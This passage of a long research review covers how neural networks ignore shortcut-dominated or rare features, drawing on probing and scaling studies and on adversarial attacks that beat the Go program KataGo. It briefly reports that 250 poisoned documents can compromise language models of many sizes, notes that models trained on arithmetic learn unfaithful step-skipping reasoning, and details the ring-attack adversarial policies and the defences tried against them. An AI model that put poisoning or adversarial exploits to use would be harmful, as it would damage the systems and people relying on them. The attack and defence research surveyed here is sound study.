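which means that strengthening feature 1 weakens the response to feature 2. They proved that this happens for two features whose learning is coupled, in a simplified network whose output is a linear function of its weights. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" mixes predictivity with availability. Starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature remains reliable on new data, ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting.

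Real shortcuts usually fail on some training examples, and those examples keep the core feature's gradient alive. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculated by how much. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label in a share λ of the examples, and the network has learned to trust it exactly that much. In the examples where it agrees, the network gives the right answer a probability λ, so 1 − p is 1 − λ. Where it disagrees, 1 − p is λ. The average is

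λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

Without a shortcut the average would be 1/2, so the shortcut multiplies the core feature's gradient by 4λ(1 − λ):

| Shortcut agrees with the label | Core gradient, relative to no shortcut |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.96 |
| 90% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0 |

A shortcut that is always right leaves no gradient for learning the core feature, while one that is right 99 per cent of the time only slows that learning. Qiu and colleagues tested this with parity functions, which depend on whether a set of inputs contains an odd or even number of −1s, and gave the network an endless supply of new examples. Even with a 99 per cent shortcut, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. Shortcuts that were harder to learn caused shorter delays, but even one almost as complex as the core feature delayed learning substantially.

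Starvation leads to roughly the outcome that description length predicts, because the core feature gets no gradient when it would save no bits. But unlike the formula for description length, starvation depends on which feature the network learns first.

### Reading the ignored feature before and after training

The shuffling tests show what affects a network's output, but not what its representations contain. To find out what training did to ignored features, Hermann and Lampinen fitted probes to networks before and after training.

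Their pictures each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They trained AlexNet to classify one of these features while the other two were irrelevant. Training made the relevant feature easier for a probe to read, unless it had already been perfectly readable in the untrained network. The irrelevant features became harder to read, but probes still did better than chance. The information bottleneck predicts changes in these directions, though its optimum would remove the irrelevant features completely.

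They then made two features redundant, so that each shape, for example, always came in the same colour. After training, colour could be read almost perfectly from the network's upper layers, but shape much less well. In some layers, shape had even become less readable than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly. Between shape and texture, the network favoured shape. This order matched the untrained network, where colour was the most readable feature and texture the least. The information bottleneck can't explain the order, because shape and colour carry identical information when they always occur together.

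In another experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs. One linear layer could extract the feature in the first 16, but the feature in the other 16 required an exclusive-or, the kind of rule needed for the sign with two lamps. The network relied more on the easier feature even when that feature predicted the correct answer only 80 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the harder one.

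The small training set explains this result better than starvation, which is not enough on its own because a shortcut with 80 per cent agreement would still leave 64 per cent of the core gradient. The harder feature would save about 0.25 bits per example, or 65 bits over all 256 examples. If its rule takes more than 65 extra bits to describe, the crossover formula favours the easier feature.

When the network ignored the harder feature, even non-linear probes could barely recover it. Yet a probe could read a single input from the same layer with about 80 per cent accuracy. The network had therefore kept partial information about the inputs without combining them, so it mostly never computed the feature. Some erasure probably contributed too. If the rule combined two inputs, and a probe could read each with 80 per cent accuracy and independent errors, combining the readings would give the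 right answer only 68 per cent of the time.

### Recovering the core feature from the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that ignored features often survive. They used Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the standard training set, 95 per cent of the birds appear against the matching background of water or land. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on three versions and tested them on ordinary pictures and on birds against plain grey. The accuracies below are for the worst-performing group:

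| Training birds on matching backgrounds | Ordinary pictures | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The background badly misled the last network, but its knowledge of birds was intact. Without the background, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained only on grey pictures, which scored 95.5 per cent. The network was also still using the bird, which always affected the output, though the background sometimes outweighed it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the output scores for a picture were close to the scores for the bird alone plus those for the background alone.

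These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they did not have to learn to recognise birds while the shortcut was available. In a stricter test, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-20 from random weights. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the shortcut and a harder core feature in the bottom half. The core feature was a digit (7 or 9), an item of clothing (coat or dress), or a vehicle (car or truck).

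When the shortcut was always right in training, the network got every picture wrong in at least one group where the two halves disagreed. Kirichenko and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the network's last convolutional layer, using pictures in which the shortcut did not help. The classifier recovered the digit and the clothing with high accuracy, but not the vehicle. When the shortcut was right only 99 or 95 per cent of the time, the classifier recovered all three almost as well as a network trained without any shortcut.

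Shah and colleagues' pictures of cars and trucks were an extreme case, because the shortcut was perfect and far simpler than the core feature. Even here, it is unclear whether the network erased the information about the vehicle or never computed it, because Kirichenko and colleagues tried only a linear reader.

The recoverable features fit neither compression account well. An ideal bottleneck would store only the label, and the shortest description would leave out any core feature that a perfect shortcut makes redundant. Some of the core feature may have been readable before training, but Kirichenko and colleagues checked that the networks learned more about it during training.

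### Why the shortcut stays

Retraining only the last layer improves such networks. In the small networks Qiu and colleagues studied, one group of units responded to the shortcut and a separate group gradually learned the core feature. Retraining helped by reducing the weights from the first group relative to those from the second. With real images, they could not label the units directly, but few had large weights both for reading the shortcut and for reading the core feature, which suggests a similar division.

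Ordinary training left the shortcut units in place even after the network had learned the core feature. The loss explains this. Let a be the strength of the network's response to the core feature and b the strength of its response to the shortcut. With φ as the function that turns a score into a probability, the average loss is

−λ log φ(a + b) − (1 − λ) log φ(a − b)

At λ = 0.9, if the network has not learned the core feature (a = 0), the loss is lowest at b = 2.2. When a is large, the loss is still lowest at a b of about 1.1, because the shortcut adds confidence in nine examples out of ten, which outweighs a small loss of confidence in the tenth. At λ = 0.6, the best b is only about 0.4 when a is 0 and 0.2 when a is large, and in the experiments the network gradually forgot shortcuts of that strength.

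This persistence fits poorly with the information bottleneck theory. In these data the core feature determines the label, so the shortcut adds no information about the label and the optimal encoder would drop it. The experiments also weaken the idea that networks always learn shortcuts before core features. On "staircase" functions, which a network can learn one step at a time, the network learned both together.

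The experiments suggest that a feature a network ignores usually remains readable and often still has some influence on the output. It may be missing when the shortcut predicts the label perfectly and is much simpler than the feature, or when there are too few examples to justify learning a complicated feature. Training can also make a redundant feature less readable than it was at the start, but usually does not remove it.

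### Transformers on parity problems

These experiments did not use transformers. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared a small transformer with a multilayer perceptron, a plain network in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. Each feature was the parity of an unknown half of the bits in a string, meaning whether that half contained an odd number of ones. Longer strings made a feature less available, and random errors in the labels made it less predictive.

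One experiment gave a perceptron and a transformer five weak features, each right 60 per cent of the time, and one strong feature that was always right. If the weak features were independent within each class, the best vote among them would be right 68 per cent of the time. With 8,000 training examples, both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but generally did not learn to use the strong feature when its string had ten or more bits. When the weak features were only two bits long, this failure began when the strong feature's string reached 14 bits. With an endless supply of new examples, the perceptron did better, but the transformer often did worse.

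Description length predicts the perceptron's improvement, since a complicated rule shortens the total description when there is enough data. The transformer's results show that the number of training steps also matters. Trained for 10,000 steps on one 18-bit feature, the transformer got 76 per cent of new examples right with 8,000 training examples but only 50 per cent with 80,000. In the second case it had not fitted even its training data. With ten times as many steps, it learned the feature perfectly from the 80,000 examples. When two features competed and the transformer's training time grew with the data, both networks used the better feature in every case tested with at least 80,000 examples, as the crossover formula would suggest.

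Paren concludes that transformers tolerate noisy labels better than perceptrons but have more trouble with complicated features. The comparison is rough, because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights and was trained with different settings. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that transformers coped better with errors in the input features than LSTMs, an older design for reading sequences, but that their preference for simple functions can prevent them from learning the rule that holds for clean data.

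### Language and vision-language models

Recent evidence from vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, supports the first part of the rule. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of a picture that a question was about and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Across six models and three sets of questions about what pictures show, the probabilities hardly changed in 40 to 97 per cent of cases. Blurring the whole picture nearly always had an effect in Qwen3-VL-8B, the model tested this way, so it was not ignoring pictures altogether.

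Zhang then took 83 pictures on which that model had been insensitive and trained probes on the image-processing part of each of the six models. The probes distinguished blurred from clear versions with 72 to 79 per cent accuracy. The models' top answers changed on only 2 to 11 per cent of the same pictures, so the models mostly did not use the information about blur that the probes detected.

Zhang measures the gap as the difference between those two percentages, which overstates it. A probe that guesses is right half the time, while an answer that ignores the picture never changes. The selection of the 83 pictures also built in a low rate of change for the model used to choose them, though this does not explain the low rates in the other five models. Detecting blur is easier than reading the detail needed to answer the question. An unchanged answer can also be right. On one set of questions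 about whether objects were present, Qwen3-VL-8B had an error rate of 10.5 per cent on the least sensitive fifth of the samples and zero on the most sensitive fifth. On another set, the least sensitive fifth had the lower error rate, at 15 per cent compared with 25 per cent for the most sensitive fifth.

Expectations learned from text may be the shortcut in such cases, possibly including Zhou and colleagues' three-legged ostrich. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested models on classic visual illusions and found that many gave the same answer after an edit changed what the picture showed. It lists familiar language patterns as one likely cause, alongside low resolution and tangled visual representations. Predicting the usual answer takes few extra bits if the language model has already learned it, which would fit the description-length explanation. But none of these studies controlled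 the training data, so they can't test the crossover.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) cautions that a probe may fail because it reads an average over the whole picture. Information about which property belongs to which object can be hard to recover from that average but still present in the separate lists of numbers for each image patch.

Text-only language models show a similar gap between what their hidden states encode and what they answer. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) described optimisation problems to models and asked for numerical properties of each. Probes could read such properties from the hidden states even when the models could not reliably state them, and some models confidently gave wrong numbers. The hidden states of all five models tested were about as useful for choosing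 the best algorithm for a problem as features experts designed by hand.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three post-training methods on data with misleading correlations built into 10 or 90 per cent of it. Models often did worse with 90 per cent, but not always, and no method was best on every task. The tests measured only performance, so they don't show whether the ignored features remained readable.

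A theoretical paper predicts much more complete erasure. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) considers a language model that can earn the same training reward from a shortcut S or from a causal feature C. It argues that the model's representation Z will satisfy

I(Z;C|S) ≤ ε

for some small ε, so that Z contains almost nothing about C beyond what S already reveals. The argument assumes that shortcuts are much easier to learn, and concludes that training favours representations that depend on the shortcut alone. Taken literally, this conflicts with the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues, since a state that identifies the prompt also retains C. Read as a claim about what a probe can easily recover, it describes the car-and-truck case but not the many cases in which probes succeed.

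Ignored features may be more likely to be absent when a model must work them out in several steps. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained small language models on arithmetic modulo 38, with the intermediate steps written out. Some problems contained a number, such as 0, 2 or 19, that correlated directly with the solution. Throughout training, the models relied more on skipping steps when such a number was present. If a model also skips the calculation internally, it never computes the intermediate result.

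## Does a feature's rarity decide whether it is learned, and does scale help?

In most of the experiments so far, networks ignored a feature because an easier one predicted the same labels. A network can also fail to learn a feature that has no substitute, if the feature is so rare that using the network's limited capacity for something else lowers the average loss more. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) worked out when this happens, first in a small mathematical model and then in language models. They found that whether a network learns a feature depends on the combination of how rare the feature is, how large the network is, and how much the feature reduces the error when it occurs.

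### Ranking features by utility

The mathematical model is a network that learns a mixture of simple tasks. Each example belongs to one task and consists of a list of random numbers. The right answer depends on certain weighted sums of these numbers, called the task's features, and no two tasks share a feature. An encoder reduces the list to N numbers, where N is the encoder's width. Each task has its own decoder, which computes the answer from those N numbers.

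Every feature has a size, which is the squared error that results on its task if the encoder leaves the feature out. The effect on the average loss also depends on how often the task occurs, so Huang and colleagues define

utility = frequency of the task × size of the feature

The average loss is the sum of the utilities of the features the encoder leaves out, so an encoder of width N minimises the loss by keeping the N features with the highest utility.

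Suppose a common task has features of size 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so that the jth feature has size 1/j². A rare task makes up one example in 1,000 and has a single feature of size 1, with a utility of 0.001. The common task's 31st feature has a utility of 0.999/961, or about 0.00104, and its 32nd has 0.999/1,024, or about 0.00098. The first 31 places therefore go to the common task, and the rare feature enters only at width 32. The same calculation gives the other rows:

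| Frequency of the rare task | Utility of its feature | Width at which it enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 32 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000, weighted tenfold in the loss | 0.001 | 32 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1,000 |

When the rare task occurs 1 time in 1,000, the best encoder of width 31 explains 98 per cent of the variation in the common task and none in the rare one. Representing the rare task would raise the average loss by only 0.00004, but that is enough to exclude it.

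Trained networks followed the ranking closely. In the simplest test, 32 tasks had one feature each, so the kth most common task should first be learned at width k. The results matched this as precisely as the choice of widths allowed. Even after a million training steps, ten times the usual number, the networks did no better on the tasks left out than by always predicting the average. The description-length crossover, by contrast, puts no limit on the size of the network, so with enough examples any useful rule saves more description length than it adds.

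Frequency alone did not determine the order in which networks learned features. When the rarer tasks had more large features, networks learned some features of the rarest task before minor features of more common tasks.

### Storing more features than there are places

In this model, an omitted feature is erased completely. The input numbers are independent and normally distributed, so the features the encoder keeps carry no information about the ones it omits. Real networks have more ways to keep a rare feature. For example, a detector for an unusual road sign could reuse existing detectors for edges and colours, whereas the tasks in the model have nothing in common.

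Real networks can also store more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, explains that this works when few features are present at once. Reading one feature then picks up only a little interference from the others, and a non-linear decoder can suppress most of it.

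Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied a toy network trained to reconstruct features of different frequencies. With a training penalty that shrinks the weights, the network stored only the most common features. When they reversed the penalty, it stored nearly all the features, but the rarer ones more weakly and with more overlap. The output layers of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights resembled the second case. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, found that language models also develop a small group of neurons that disproportionately influence the prediction of rare tokens.

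Superposition therefore makes the cut-off less sharp, and a rare feature that the ranking predicts is absent may instead be weakly represented. But the features Liu, Liu and Gore examined in language models were single tokens. Storing a token is much easier than computing a cue that depends on several tokens, so their result provides little evidence about rare cues of that kind.

### How a small network overwrites a rare task

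The ranking describes the end of training, but not how a small network fails along the way. Take the encoder of width 31 after it has learned the 31 best common features. An example of the rare task now turns one of its places slightly towards the rare feature. For a turn through an angle θ, the average loss changes by

(utility of the displaced feature − utility of the rare feature) × sin²θ

If the weakest common feature has a utility of 0.00104 and the rare feature has a utility of 0.001, turning a place in the network from the common feature toward the rare one raises the loss, and training on common examples turns it back. At width 32, the weakest common feature has a utility of only 0.00098, so the same turn lowers the loss and training continues it.

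Huang and colleagues also calculated how fast the rare feature fades in a network with a single unit. Each common example multiplies the remaining angle by about 1 − 2η, where η is the step size. If η is 0.001, about 88 per cent of the angle remains after 64 common examples, but only 8 per cent after 1,280.

A wider network avoids this because it can learn the common tasks thoroughly, after which their examples hardly change the weights. These weaker updates help preserve the rare feature because it has its own examples. In gradient starvation, the same weakening is harmful because the easy and hard features occur in the same examples.

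To test this explanation, Huang and colleagues withheld the rarest task for 64 to 1,280 steps at a time, then reintroduced it in a single batch with enough examples to keep its overall frequency the same. After the longest gap, the rare task made up almost 400 of the batch's 512 examples. Narrow networks learned the task from each such batch but forgot nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to build on. Networks of every width had learned less of the task by the end when the gaps were longer, but the reduction was far greater in narrow networks. Since overall frequency stayed the same, it cannot explain the difference.

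### Planting rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion weights, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with an invented task. They assigned the numbers 0 to 99 to 100 random tokens. In the comparison task, the model saw two of these tokens and had to predict a third token that indicated whether the first had the smaller number. In the addition task, it had to predict the token for the sum of the two numbers, starting again from 0 after 99. The models trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and were tested on the other half, so they could not pass the test by memorising pairs.

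The tasks appeared at rates ranging from about 1,000 times per batch to once every ten batches. When the comparison task appeared 10 to 100 times per batch, models of all sizes improved on it along roughly the same path, relative to their progress on ordinary text. At one appearance per batch, the smaller models levelled off one by one while the larger ones kept improving. Larger models also did better on the rare task for the same amount of computation. On the addition task, only larger models that saw frequent examples learned to handle new pairs.

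Spacing also mattered on the comparison task. A model given 100 examples once every 100 batches had a higher loss than a model given one example in every batch.

In a model that had learned to compare, the first layer represented the order of the 100 tokens along a single direction. Moving a token's representation along that direction changed the answer as expected in 96 per cent of cases, so the model was using this feature. Smaller models represented the order less clearly. They received both tokens, so they had probably never computed the order, although a linear probe can't rule out that they stored it in a more complicated form.

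Huang and colleagues also looked for interference among the neurons that mattered most for the comparison task. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the gradient that would improve the task, where 0 means the directions are unrelated. In the 1-billion-weight model it averaged less than 0.0001 and varied by about 0.02 from batch to batch. In the 20-million-weight model it averaged 0.10 and varied by 0.09, so ordinary text kept disturbing the same weights. Some of this difference would exist without any learning, because random directions are closer to perpendicular in larger spaces. This is consistent with the proposed explanation that extra room protects the rare task.

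These runs cannot show that the small models would never have learned the task. Training stopped after about 50,000 steps, and all the models started from the same learning rate, which may not have suited every size equally well.

### A threshold that moves with size

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mix of invented biographies and web text. A model with 70 million weights remembered almost none of 320,000 biographies when these made up a quarter of its data, and improved steadily only when their share exceeded 30 per cent. At a share of 20 per cent, it still remembered almost none after training long enough to see each biography about 3,000 times.

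Their explanation resembles the utility ranking. A model with limited capacity minimizes its loss by using each bit of capacity where it reduces loss most. Below a certain frequency, learning any biography reduces loss less than using the same capacity to learn more web text. This predicts that deleting some biographies could help, because each remaining one would appear more often in the same share of the data. The prediction held for a model with 410 million weights, which scored near zero on 1.28 million biographies but about 40 per cent when Gu and colleagues discarded almost half of them.

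They also measured how the frequency threshold depends on model size. On their fitted curve, a model ten times as large can learn biographies about 14 times rarer.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) is compatible with a threshold based on a feature's share of the data, although it seems to contradict one. In its experiments, 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models with 600 million to 13 billion weights about equally. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, so the malicious documents made up a much smaller share of their data. But these models were also about 22 times as large as the smallest, and the curve from Gu and colleagues, if it extends that far, would lower the threshold about 35-fold, enough to offset the smaller share. A cue that sharply changes the predicted text also has a large size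 in the utility formula, so it can be worth learning from few examples.

### Exceptions to a regular rule

A rare cue often marks an exception to a rule the network is also learning. Children learning English sometimes say "went" correctly, then say "goed" for a while, and later return to "went". Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, looked for the same pattern in a small network that had to learn a sine curve. In one stretch of the curve, which contained about 15 per cent of the training points, the correct values were 0.8 higher than the sine.

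Sabatelli measured the offset between the network's output and the sine in the exceptional stretch, where 0 means that the network followed the rule and 0.8 that it had learned the exception. The offset was about 0.65 early in training, fell to 0.43 as the network learned the sine, and then rose towards 0.8. It fell by about 0.5 when exceptions made up 2.5 per cent of the data, but hardly at all when they made up 40 per cent. The network seems to partly learn the exceptions, lose them as it learns the rule, and then learn them again.

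However, the early success may not have been learning. The sine averages about −0.70 in the part of the stretch that Sabatelli measured, so a network that output zero everywhere would already have an offset of 0.70. This would then explain why the pattern was absent in the one case that used a different curve. That curve is positive in the same place, so a zero output would give an offset of about −0.48, and the network had no early success to lose. The later part of the result is more secure. While the network was learning the rule, its errors on the exceptions grew, especially when exceptions were rare, but it eventually learned them.

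### Why large networks memorise rare examples

An older line of work seems to point the other way, since it found that large networks remember rare examples very well. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorisation of a training example as

P(correct on the example, when training includes it) − P(correct on the example, when training excludes it)

A value near 1 means that the network gets the example right only because it has seen that very example.

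Feldman explained why memorising rare examples can be useful. Real data sets contain many small subpopulations, such as birds of an unusual species seen from an odd angle, and some of them appear only once in training. A single example may represent a group that will appear again in testing, or it may be an outlier or a labelling mistake. A learner can't tell which from one example, so it has to memorise the useless ones to benefit from the useful ones. In a numerical example with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, about 17 per cent of the examples were the only one from their subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, the best possible error rate was about 15 per cent, and failing to fit those single examples added about 7 percentage points.

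Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, about 32 per cent of the training pictures had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. They found 1,641 pairs in which training on a memorised picture raised accuracy on a test picture of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 1,462 test pictures, 1,298 of which depended this strongly on only one training picture.

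This doesn't refute the utility ranking, because the image classifiers had many more weights than training examples and were trained on each picture repeatedly. A language model is trained on far more text than its weights can store, and usually on most of it only once or a few times. Feldman's theory does agree with the ranking when capacity is short, because methods that limit memorisation, including shrinking a model after training, do the most damage to rare groups.

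### Remembering an example without learning the cue

A network can memorise an example of a rare cue without learning the cue. Suppose a road classifier was trained on one photograph of the "bridge closed" sign and outputs "stop" for it. It may have learned to respond to the sign, or to the hedge and lamp post beside it. The memorisation value could be 1 in both cases, but only a network that had learned the sign would output "stop" at the next closed bridge.

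Feldman and Zhang's measurements suggest that memorising a training picture usually helps a network with similar pictures and little else. On CIFAR-100, they removed the memorised training pictures that had strongly influenced at least one test picture. Accuracy on the influenced test pictures fell from 72 to 45 per cent, which accounted for nearly all of the fall in overall accuracy from 76.1 to 73.5 per cent. The training pictures with the strongest influence were nearly always near-duplicates of the test pictures or photographs taken together with them.

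Memorisation can even prevent a network from learning the cue. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) built a version of the problem with cows and camels. The animal always determined the label, while the background matched the label in 90 per cent of the training examples and was easier to learn. The network first relied on the background, but it then learned the animal from the mismatched examples and classified new examples correctly. When each example also contained random details of its own, the network used those details to memorise the mismatched examples instead of learning the animal. Its training loss reached zero, so there was no error left to correct its reliance on the background, and it classified new examples by background.

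Memorising examples can also be a step towards learning a cue. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a network can combine features from separately memorised rare examples to handle new cases. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, large networks had to retain something from each batch of rare examples before they could find the general rule. To test whether a network has learned the cue, we can check that it responds correctly to the cue in examples that share nothing else with the ones it has seen. The OLMo models were given a version of this test, because half of the pairs never appeared in training.

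### What larger models still miss

Larger models do learn many of the rare facts that smaller models miss. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the preceding passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, and the rate was only a few percentage points lower for facts from little-read pages than for those from popular pages.

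Recall was much worse. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as known only if the model correctly answered four questions about it without the passage, two in each direction, such as which band first played at a certain club and where that band first played. The same models failed on 25 to 33 per cent of the facts when they answered without writing out any reasoning, and recall was often more than 25 percentage points lower for rare facts than for popular ones. With reasoning, the models recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

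Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the scoring, since a fact counted as stored if the model passed at least one of two tests, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly. The same standard applied to popular and rare facts, so it does not readily explain why rare facts did so much worse. Rare facts that were stored but not recalled resemble unused input features more than erased ones. The study provides little evidence about facts too obscure for Wikipedia, or about cues that a model must compute from the input, such as a ring of connected stones in Go.

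The frequency threshold still applies to these. It falls as models grow, but a rarer or less useful feature can always lie below it. In the worked example, weighting the rare task ten times as heavily had the same effect on its place in the ranking as increasing the width from 32 to 100. Huang and colleagues likewise suggest that showing a model more examples of a task may be more efficient than enlarging the model, but enlarging it doesn't require knowing beforehand which rare feature is missing.

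## Did superhuman Go programs lose the feature that beats them?

The best-documented case of a very strong network mishandling a rare feature is in the board game Go. Programs have beaten the world's best players since 2016, yet an opponent that plays like a beginner can beat the strongest of them by getting it to build a ring of stones. The programs receive the whole board as input, including the ring, so the failure must arise in what the networks compute from that input.

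### Groups, liberties and rings

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and removes its stones. At the end, the player who controls more of the board wins.

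A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture it, and a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. Groups without two eyes often end up in a race, in which each side tries to fill the other's liberties first.

Most groups of stones branch like a tree, but occasionally one closes into a ring, often with enemy stones inside it. The usual capture rule still applies, so the opponent can take the whole ring by filling all its liberties, inside and out.

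### How KataGo plays and learns

KataGo is a free Go program that David Wu published in 2019. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Tree search then improves on these first guesses by trying promising moves, applying the network to the resulting positions, and continuing from the ones that look best. The amount of search is counted in visits, roughly the number of positions examined for each move.

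The network learns from self-play, in which the program plays against itself using search. Training adjusts the network to predict each game's winner and the moves the search favored. The network therefore learns mostly from positions that two copies of the same player tend to reach.

### An opponent that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program to beat it. The attacker could not see KataGo's weights, but it could run the network on any position, and its search used the network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned only from games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved.

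The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this trick completely, so Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker against the corrected program. This one found the ring:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
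| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

The attacking program is weak at ordinary Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and in more than 2,300 games on a public server it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is beginner level. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied its games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other players used the method to beat several other leading programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt. The weakness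 therefore extends beyond one network's weights, although the attacking program won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against.

In one game against this attack, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20 the attacker began a small square group that was dead by normal standards. From move 74 the attacker slowly surrounded KataGo's stones in that part of the board, and those stones joined up into a ring. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In such games KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often reversed this estimate just one move before the capture.

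Search can miss this blunder because it depends on the network to select moves and judge the results. If the network rates the ring as safe, defending it looks like a wasted move. Partly trained attackers set traps that would close within a move or two, and these almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Successful attacks on KataGo with search usually needed a capture at least three moves away.

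### Three defences and their fresh attackers

From December 2022, Wu started one in 1,250 of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. Wu chose the positions by hand and included contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. Over the next months, the original attacker's win rate against KataGo without search fell from 100 to 6 per cent. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks. The retrained attacker won 47 per cent of games against a May 2023 version with 4,096 visits, and 17.5 per cent of only 40 games when that version had 100,000 visits. The further training also reduced its win rate against the old KataGo from 97 to 56 per cent, so the two networks evidently had somewhat different weaknesses.

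Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and added two others. One was a series of nine rounds, in each of which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which uses attention to combine information from distant parts of the board. New attackers beat all three:

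| Defended program | New attacker | Program's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
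| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers received different amounts of training and the programs differ in strength. They do show that the defences have some value. The December 2023 network, using 65,536 visits, lost only 27 per cent of games to the same ring attacker, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI. In the nine-round series, each new KataGo soon won more than 95 per cent of games against the attacker it had trained on, and finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. But the defended programs kept losing to new rings that differed in size, position and the shape of the enemy group inside, even though a human would handle them in the same way as the earlier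 ones.

KataGo also blunders in a rare situation that doesn't involve a ring, again despite having the relevant information. In the "gift" attack, it needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot capture one in return, because the superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. The mistake revives one of the attacker's dead groups. KataGo had trained under the superko rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

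### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

There seem to be no published win rates for newly trained attackers against KataGo networks from 2025 or 2026, so the evidence for these years comes from people who work with the program. In a March 2026 interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more hand-added examples. But Wu called the issue "still unsolved" from the standpoint of fundamental research, and expects some particular combination of a large ring and other complications to still make the network fail.

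In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone handicap. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz, in *go lives*, that rings had nothing to do with the win. He added that the obvious ring attacks no longer work against KataGo, but that many other exploitable mistakes probably exist and may be harder for people to understand. Morse's view fits Wu's account, but it is an expert's impression, and the networks of 2023 and 2024 also resisted the old attacks until somebody trained a new attacker.

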